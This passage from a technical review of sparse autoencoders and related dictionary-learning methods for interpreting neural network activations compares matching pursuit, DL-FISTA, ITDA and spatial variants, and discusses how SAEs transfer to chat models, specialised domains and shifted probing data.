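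Costa and colleagues then increased the correlation between siblings, with ten runs at each setting. The matching pursuit SAE handled low and moderate correlation. At high correlation, it got worse at both separating the levels and preserving the structure among siblings, and eventually it preserved the separation but not the sibling structure.

On real activations from four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, the matching pursuit SAE explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active features. Its dictionary atoms overlapped more overall, but the atoms active together overlapped less than in other SAEs. This lower overlap is partly a product of the algorithm. After matching pursuit subtracts an atom, similar atoms match the residual poorly, so it rarely selects them next, whatever the network's real features are.

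CLIP places images and their captions in one space, and Costa and colleagues used it to look for features that both kinds of input share. For each feature they computed

modality score = average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on text)

A score near 1 means that the feature responds almost only to images, and a score near 0 means that it responds almost only to text. Most features of ordinary SAEs scored near 0 or 1, while many features of the matching pursuit SAE scored in between. Costa and colleagues suggest that the first steps of matching pursuit remove what is specific to images or text, leaving shared content for later steps. But a feature that fits leftover noise would also respond about equally to both, so an intermediate score doesn't show that a feature has a shared meaning.

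Costa and colleagues present the method as a way to study hierarchical structure, not as a better replacement for other SAEs. They warn that its assumptions may be poorly suited to flat or entangled features, and that greedy selection may be brittle under heavy noise.

A later test on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B gave much less encouraging results. The dictionaries had about 32,000 features and were trained on 300 million tokens. The test compared matching pursuit SAEs, with averages of about 85 and 265 active features, to BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same numbers of active features and the same training data.

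| Measure | Matching pursuit SAEs compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | best at both sparsity levels |
| Sparse probing with 1 or 16 features | worse by a notable margin |
| Absorption | much worse |
| Dead features | none, without any special countermeasure |
| Training time | about 24 hours, compared with about 2 |

In sparse probing, a classifier must recognise a concept, such as the topic of a text, from only a few features of the code. The matching pursuit SAEs did worse at both limits in a test on more than 140 datasets. The researcher concluded that these SAEs probably improve reconstruction by means other than learning the model's features better, and advised against using them as a first choice for interpretability work.

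The result on absorption is surprising, since Costa and colleagues designed the method to handle hierarchies. The earlier dog example, where reusing the atoms as encoder weights prevented absorption, suggests an explanation. Matching pursuit also reuses its atoms, but it loses this protection because subtracting the combined atom leaves nothing for the "animal" atom to match.

Whether training favours the combined atom depends on the limit on steps. If there are enough steps for every active feature, separate atoms for "animal" and "dog" reconstruct a dog exactly in two steps, and doing it in one step with the combined atom has no benefit. In a language model, an activation probably contains more features than the permitted number of steps can explain. Coding a dog in one step then leaves another step to reduce the remaining error, so absorption improves reconstruction. This advantage may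 not appear in a small synthetic hierarchy.

The Gemma test used only a few training runs on one layer. The researcher described it as not rigorous and did not examine what the features represented. But its result agrees with SynthSAEBench, where the matching pursuit SAE also reconstructed activations best but recovered the true features poorly. Both tests trained the dictionary and the inference method together, so they are evidence against learning a dictionary this way, but they do not test using a solver on a dictionary learned by other means.

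### Sparse coding on Pythia and Gemma

DL-FISTA also learns its dictionary with per-sample inference, but without greedy selection. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* applied it to layer 4 of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 dictionary features, and to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384. For each of eight text classification datasets, the team trained separate logistic classifiers on the DL-FISTA codes, SAE codes and raw activations, then tested them on held-out texts.

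| Input to the classifier | Mean accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | Mean accuracy, Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| SAE codes | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by between 0.31 and 2.24 percentage points, and on average removed about a fifth of the SAE's errors. Its lead over the raw activations was much smaller, at 0.17 points. That lead was a little over twice the standard error across three random seeds, and the raw activations did better on two of the eight datasets. On Pythia, DL-FISTA's lead over the raw activations was also 0.17 points, about equal to the reported spread of the raw-activation results.

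The paper concludes that SAE codes never do better than raw activations, but on one news dataset the SAE scored 94.62% and raw activations scored 94.55%. That difference is too small to matter in practice, as are most of DL-FISTA's leads over raw activations. The experiment shows more convincingly that per-sample inference works on a dictionary of 16,384 features without losing much information from the activations.

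Unlike the sparse probing of the matching pursuit SAEs, this probing let the classifier use the entire code. It could therefore combine hundreds of features, none of which had to represent the concept by itself. A code that preserves more of the activation has an advantage in such a test, whatever its individual features mean. The raw activations come close to the top for the same reason, although they have no interpretable features. A classifier limited to one feature would better test whether DL-FISTA learned the right features.

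The experiment also changed the dictionary and the inference method together. The synthetic experiments in the same paper suggest that the dictionary may account for much of the gain, and running FISTA on the TopK SAE's dictionary would help separate the two effects. Training and test texts came from the same datasets, and according to the paper, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts. These results therefore don't show whether DL-FISTA handles new combinations better than an SAE does.

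### Dictionaries made of sampled activations

Training can be cheaper if no one has to optimise the dictionary. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use activations from the language model as atoms. They start with a few common activations and process the training data as follows:

1. Code each new activation with matching pursuit, using the atoms collected so far.
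2. Measure the squared reconstruction error.
3. If the error exceeds a chosen threshold, scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.

The threshold determines the dictionary's size, since a stricter one adds more atoms. ITDA has no trained encoder and learns its dictionary without gradient descent. It needs about 1% of the training time and data that an SAE needs. On GPT-2 Small, training took eight minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for SAEs of various sizes. Leask and colleagues also trained dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on one consumer graphics card, though they collected the models' activations separately.

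These savings apply to training, but coding each later activation still takes about as much computation as one encoder pass per active feature. ITDA is therefore most attractive for very large models, or for someone who needs many dictionaries but will use each one only briefly.

Leask and colleagues also measured loss recovered. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Leask and colleagues do not recommend ITDA as a general replacement for SAEs where good ones already exist.

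Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations better than ordinary SAEs, while ITDA did worse than ordinary SAEs on the same model. Both methods compute codes with matching pursuit, so the dictionary is the most likely reason for the different outcomes. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different measures and training sets, but it suggests that a solver cannot make up for a weak dictionary on real activations, just as it cannot on synthetic ones.

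An ITDA atom is also an odd candidate for a feature because it is copied from an activation, and if that activation is a sum of several features, so is the atom. Suppose the first atom is d₁ + d₂ and a later one is d₁. Representing d₂ then requires subtracting the second atom from the first, even if the network uses only positive strengths. ITDA allows negative strengths, though large ones made up only 0.0007% of strengths on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

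Some atoms are still interpretable. One from the Llama dictionary came from the word "surprising" and responded to expressions of surprise and amazement. Another came from the word "a" but responded to offers of help with homework, the subject of the surrounding text. An atom's source thus gives a first guess at its meaning, but the guess can be wrong. These examples do not show how many atoms have a clear meaning, because Leask and colleagues picked them by hand.

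The source tokens can also be used to compare models, because two models can process the same texts. Leask and colleagues measured the share of source tokens that two models' dictionaries had in common. They used this measure to match corresponding layers in separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small with 88% accuracy, and of GPT-2 Medium with 89%. SAE atoms have no source tokens and would need to be matched some other way.

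### Features shared by neighbouring inputs

Every method so far codes each activation without regard to its neighbours. In the usual probabilistic interpretation of the objective, this amounts to assuming that the codes at different positions are independent. Mencattini and colleagues argue that images violate this assumption, because an object usually covers several adjacent patches. They note that matching pursuit SAEs also make this assumption.

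They checked whether real activations depend on position. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image. Using patches from the same image controlled for the resemblance that patches of one image share regardless of position. Nearby patches also remained more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last.

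Their alternative splits each code into a smooth part s, which neighbouring patches should share, and a local part r for edges and small details. For the smooth part, the new objective adds a penalty proportional to

Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches i and j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of each pair. A similar term with the opposite effect encourages the local parts of neighbours to differ.

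Suppose an object covers four patches in a row. One dictionary codes all four with the same feature, and another alternates between two features, all at strength 1. If both reconstruct the patches equally well, they have the same value under the ordinary objective. With weights of 1, the sum above is zero for the single feature and 6 for the alternating features, since each of the three pairs of neighbouring patches contributes 2. The single feature therefore scores better under the new objective.

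The resulting Spatial-SAE still uses a trained encoder, which predicts the smooth part of a patch's code from the neighbouring patches alone, subtracts the corresponding reconstruction from the patch's activation, and encodes the remainder. To separate the effect of the new penalty from that of the architecture, Mencattini and colleagues also trained the same two-part encoder without the penalty. On synthetic data, adding the penalty improved F1 in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points when well tuned, so at least part of the improvement comes from the objective.

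On DINOv2, the score for each class of object was the F1 of the feature that detected it best, as a percentage of the F1 of a supervised linear probe. The average score for a TopK SAE rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A measure of how consistently the codes follow the boundaries of objects rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures also improved for ReLU, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail. The ordinary SAE explained more variance, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for patterns that change quickly. Mencattini and colleagues accept this loss because they expect recognisable concepts to lie mostly in the slow patterns, but it might not be acceptable to someone interested in textures or very small objects.

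This is good evidence that the objective caused some of the fragmentation, though a better encoder could still improve on the result. The Spatial-SAE's encoder, like an ordinary SAE encoder, only approximates the best code, which an optimiser would have to find for each image as a whole. Its amortisation gap under the new objective is unknown. Mencattini and colleagues also cite an argument that independence is a bad assumption for language, because the features of one word depend on what came before it, but their experiments cover only vision.

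### Using the network's own neurons

All of these methods assume that individual neurons are poor candidates for features. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that assumption in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports Cammarata's preliminary estimates for the open language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

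Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He interprets it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines, which also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Researchers had long taken it as evidence that networks store unrelated concepts in one neuron. Other neurons seem to acquire related meanings as they develop. One first detected the letters "iy", then responded to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

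The figure is smaller for an older model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have just one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. The figures come from different models, and they also depend on how broad a single meaning can be.

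Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes that objection. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still combine different concepts, IBTimes UK reports. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to come.

Other evidence concerns the sparsity of features rather than their meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. They used these neurons to trace which parts of a model cause its outputs.

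Where neurons are good features, the network already computes each feature's strength, so reading it requires no encoder and leaves no amortisation gap. A feed-forward neuron also has the same form as a feature in a one-pass SAE. Its input weights and nonlinearity act as the encoder, and its output weights are the direction it adds to the activation. The worry behind weak encoders is that a stronger one might find features the model doesn't compute with. This worry doesn't apply to neurons, since the model certainly computes with them.

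It does not give a code for everything in an activation. O'Neill and colleagues, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* and the Gemma test of matching pursuit all studied the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream has no neurons of its own and also contains contributions from attention and the input words. Finding out which features are present there still requires a dictionary and a method of inference.

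Even when each neuron has only one meaning, a concept can also depend on a combination of neurons. An interpreter then has to discover the combination, which is much of what a learned dictionary is for. The Hindustan Times reports an example from Nanda in which a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks, and labelling each neuron correctly would not reveal the plan.

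## Using a trained encoder on new text and altered models

Training a good SAE takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually train one on general text and apply it later to whatever they want to study. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using documents like those in the model's original training data. The team then used it to encode chat conversations in versions of the model that had been trained further, so both the text and the model differed from those the encoder was trained on.

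New text may contain familiar features in unfamiliar combinations, as in the synthetic tests of *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. If the dictionary is good, a solver can then correct the encoder's mistakes. New text may also contain a feature that has no atom in the dictionary, such as a chemical term that hardly ever occurred in training, and neither an encoder nor a solver can assign that feature.

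Fine-tuning the language model can also change a feature's direction. If the direction turns by 30 degrees, away from all the other atoms, the old atom captures at most 87% of the feature's strength and leaves a quarter of its squared length unexplained, whichever method computes the code.

Researchers can train a crosscoder to find out whether fine-tuning has added features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models but gives each feature a separate atom in each model. If a feature's atom in the base model is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that the L1 penalty can shrink the atom this much even when the feature helps to reconstruct the base model's activations. To check for this, the paper finds the multiple of the fine-tuned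 model's atom that best reconstructs the base model's activations. The feature is likely to be new only if this multiple is small.

### Longer contexts and chat models

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained and published 256 SAEs for base Llama-3.1-8B, using documents cut to 1,024 tokens. They tested two of the SAEs, from a middle layer, on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the mean squared error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The count could rise because the team had replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training.

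This is a mild decline, but the test can't show what caused it. Long documents may contain features that short ones lack, or combinations of features that the encoder wasn't trained on. Running a solver on the same activations would have helped distinguish these explanations.

He et al. also applied their SAEs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model, on about 4,000 chat histories. Except at the last layer, they saw no significant increase in the number of active features or in how much the reconstructions worsened the model's predictions. In one middle layer, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the tuned one. They caution that the smaller increase need not mean a better fit, because predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors.

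A stronger design also trains an SAE on the tuned model, to show what result is possible. *DLM-Scope* (2026) did this for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked words over many steps. At five layers from the first to the 23rd, the base model's SAE and the retrained SAE had nearly identical effects on the tuned model's loss. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the retrained SAE did on the tuned model's own responses. *DLM-Scope* suggests that the base SAE lacks directions that matter for following instructions. This is plausible, but retraining changes both the encoder and the dictionary, so either could explain the difference.

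SAEs with similar average losses can differ greatly in how well they reconstruct one important direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) continued training Gemma Scope SAEs on chat data. The original and retrained SAEs had about the same prediction loss, but the retrained ones better reconstructed the refusal direction, which is associated with the model declining a request. The reconstruction's cosine similarity to the true direction was 0.86 for the original SAEs and 0.98 for the retrained ones. About 26% of the reconstruction's squared length is orthogonal to the true direction at 0.86, compared with 4% at 0.98. The retraining again changed both the encoder and the decoder.

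How much chat training an SAE needs is less clear. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs trained from scratch on chat data with Gemma Scope SAEs that they fine-tuned on it. Both detected harmful requests better than the original SAEs, and neither was clearly better than the other, so the team recommends fine-tuning because it takes less compute. The arrangement of the data may matter too. SAE training normally packs unrelated texts into fixed-length blocks. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Block* that SAEs for chat models have better reconstruction and more interpretable features when they are trained on conversations in sequence instead.

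### Dictionaries for a single subject

A general SAE can do much worse on specialised text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages. It explained 72% of the variance in the model's activations on general text, 69% on United Nations debates, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian.

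Their remedy leaves the original SAE unchanged and trains a second, smaller one on its reconstruction errors in the new domain. The second SAE has 1,024 features, about five of which are active at a time, and its output is added to the original reconstruction. On Russian text, this raised explained variance from 46% to 73%. The table compares the method with fine-tuning the whole SAE on the debates.

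| SAE | Variance explained, general text | Active features, general text | Variance explained, UN debates | Active features, UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.719 | 50 | 0.693 | 56 |
| Original plus 1,024 new features | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |
| Fine-tuned on the debates | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |

The fine-tuned SAE performs best on the debates, but on general text it explains much less than before and activates far more features. This happens because the dictionary has a fixed number of atoms, so fine-tuning it on a narrow domain makes some atoms represent diplomatic language instead of what they represented before.

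The success of the added features suggests that the original dictionary lacked atoms for the new domains, but new atoms can also compensate for a bad encoder. If the encoder consistently underestimates an old feature's strength on Russian text, the error points along that feature's atom, and the second SAE can learn a copy of it. Koriagin and colleagues found that their new atoms resembled the old ones less than the atoms from two rival methods did. This favours the missing-feature explanation but isn't conclusive, because an error that involves several old atoms need not resemble any one of them.

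O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text. The text was 195,000 questions and answers, mostly from medical exams, totalling about 50 million tokens. They used layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models and dictionaries of 16,000 to about a million features. Compared with Gemma Scope SAEs, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance and did less damage to the model's predictions.

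The medical SAEs' errors were also harder to predict with a linear function of the activation. By Engels and colleagues' argument about linear error, this suggests that the medical SAEs had learned features the general ones lacked. Example features from the medical SAEs include infectious mononucleosis and damage to hair cells in the ear, while those from Gemma Scope include the word "often" and forms of the verb "get". These examples do not show how common such differences are.

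Some of the gain may have come from the encoder. Training on medical text also adapts the encoder's weights and thresholds to how features combine in that text, and every example in the corpus had the same layout. Running a solver on medical activations with the Gemma Scope dictionary would show how much of the gain requires new atoms.

The interpretability results also don't test the SAEs on unseen text. Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, and the automated scoring processed 49 million tokens from the same corpus. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby report no results on general text either, so it is unknown how much specialising worsens their SAEs' performance there. Results from the SAE fine-tuned on UN debates suggest that the loss could be large.

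### Probes on shifted data

Researchers have used supervised probes to test whether individual features keep their meaning on new data, which reconstruction results don't show. One might expect a probe that uses only a few SAE features to generalise better than a probe on raw activations, because it has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with logistic regression on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. They used eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. Some changed the language, some altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and some contained harder cases of the same task. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probes.

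The team then looked for the reason in three tasks on which the SAE probes had done badly. A language model ranked eight features in each probe by apparent relevance, and the team removed the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while all eight features seemed necessary in the third. These gains were much smaller than the drop on shifted data, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

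A task about the phrase "living room" gave a clearer result. One feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

This feature may detect the English phrase well. In that case, the encoder and dictionary both worked correctly, and the feature was unsuitable for a task that required the meaning. Alternatively, the French activation may contain the same direction without the encoder detecting it. Running a few solver steps on the French activations could test this, since they should switch the feature on if its atom explains part of the activation that other features do not. Kantamneni and colleagues did not run such a test, so they showed that the feature fails to transfer but not why.

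*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of an unsuitable choice of feature. The study looked in Gemma Scope SAEs built for a chat version of Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. The search used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for a linear probe on the raw activations.

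The same features gave uneven results on other datasets. At layer 31, several did well on equations with or without an undefined variable, and a few matched the linear probe on another reading dataset, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. The linear probe was also unreliable and did badly on questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people.

At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good features for the equations, the yes-or-no questions and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. The encoder activated these features well enough for classification, so the failure came from choosing features on one dataset and using them on others. But the result doesn't show that the SAE has a general feature for answerability, because a feature that succeeds on the celebrity questions might only distinguish famous names from unfamiliar ones. Combining several features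 improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on new datasets.

Smith and colleagues chose a task of more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Training examples came from a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. The shifted test used different datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. It also included harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as requests to repeat the text in capital letters.

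A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on shifted data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse on the shifted data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes generalise better than ordinary ones. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers benefit from using only a few concepts, and provides little evidence about whether an SAE decomposes activations well. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs are poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

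Another experiment by Smith and colleagues avoids much of this objection. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, which combine the contributions of all active features, so a restriction to a few features can't explain any loss in performance. The probe's AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the raw activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on shifted data. With the fine-tuned SAE, the loss on shifted data was 0.039.

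The published results show only that the SAE as a whole did worse. The reconstruction may have lost information about harmful intent, or the probe may have learned a less reliable direction from reconstructed activations. Measuring how much of the reconstruction error lies along the direction the probe found on raw activations could distinguish these explanations. If the error removed the relevant information, repeating the measurement with codes from a solver instead of the encoder would show whether the encoder or the dictionary was responsible.

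The comparison also slightly favoured the raw-activation probe, because the team had first used SAE features to clean the data. One feature activated on question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without this cleaning, the raw-activation probe might have learned to rely on punctuation.

### Checks on new data

Someone with a trained SAE can check for similar problems before interpreting its features on new text. The measurements need a baseline from held-out text similar to the training text, because the encoder makes some errors there too.

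Reconstruction error is the simplest check. It should be measured relative to the activation's variance or squared length, since both can differ between domains. The number of active features is also informative, unless a TopK rule fixes it. Neither measure is enough alone. Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of active features rose from 50 on general text to 57 on Russian but fell to 47 on chemistry, even though the SAE explained much less of the variance in both domains than on general text.

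Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two checks in an energy score:

F = ‖y − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i was active. The second term gives more weight to rare features. At strength 1, a feature that was active on 0.1% of training examples adds 6.9, while one that was active on 10% adds 2.2. A high total can come from either term, so reporting the two separately is useful.

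They tested these measures by adding typing errors to text. In a small language model trained only on simple stories without such errors, an error in every word raised the number of distinct features active in a text by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, errors in 5% of the words in exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features again rose with the error rate.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that unusual inputs make the language model use spurious concepts. The lower accuracy shows that the typing errors affected the model. But the small model's SAE wasn't trained on typing errors either, so its encoder may have activated features that the model was not using. The feature count can therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar, but not whether the model or the encoder is responsible for the extra features.

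For more specific information, one can refine the encoder's code with a few solver steps, measure how much the reconstruction error falls and what share of the active features stays the same, and compare both figures with the baseline. The refined code should have about as many active features as the original, since extra features would lower the error by themselves. If refinement lowers the error much more on the new text than on the baseline text, the encoder is probably less accurate on the new text.

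Three small cases show what these checks can detect. One uses the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, where the encoder's training data never contained features 1 and 3 together. For an input with those features at strengths 0.9 and 0.6, it returned 0.3 and 0. The other two use the two atoms at 60 degrees, with an encoder that inverts their overlap exactly. Refinement means five ISTA steps with no penalty, at the largest permitted step size.

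| New input | Encoder's squared error | Error after refinement | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar features 1 and 3 in a new combination | 0.36 | 0.006 | nearly correct, at 0.82 and 0.52 |
| Missing feature at right angles to both atoms, strength 1 | 1 | 1 | no active features |
| Missing feature halfway between the two atoms, strength 1 | 0 | 0 | both existing features at 0.58, both wrong |

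Refinement reveals the encoder's mistake in the new combination. When the missing feature is at right angles to the atoms, refinement leaves the error unchanged. When the missing feature lies between the two existing atoms, all the checks look normal because those atoms add up to exactly the right activation, even though neither of their features is present. An encoder and a solver can therefore agree completely on the wrong features.

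Real dictionaries have many more features than dimensions, so unrelated features can combine in many ways to reproduce a direction the dictionary lacks. Refinement may therefore lower the error even when the dictionary is missing the right feature, so one should check that the newly active features make sense for the text.

Better reconstruction has not reliably made features more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from about two years of research and found that newer designs were only slightly better for probing, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

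Checking whether a feature keeps its meaning in a new domain requires examples from that domain in which the concept is known to be present or absent. The translations of "living room" were such a test, and required only a phrase whose meaning was known in every language. A feature that fails this kind of test may still be useful in its original domain, but its inactivity on the new text is not evidence that the concept is absent.
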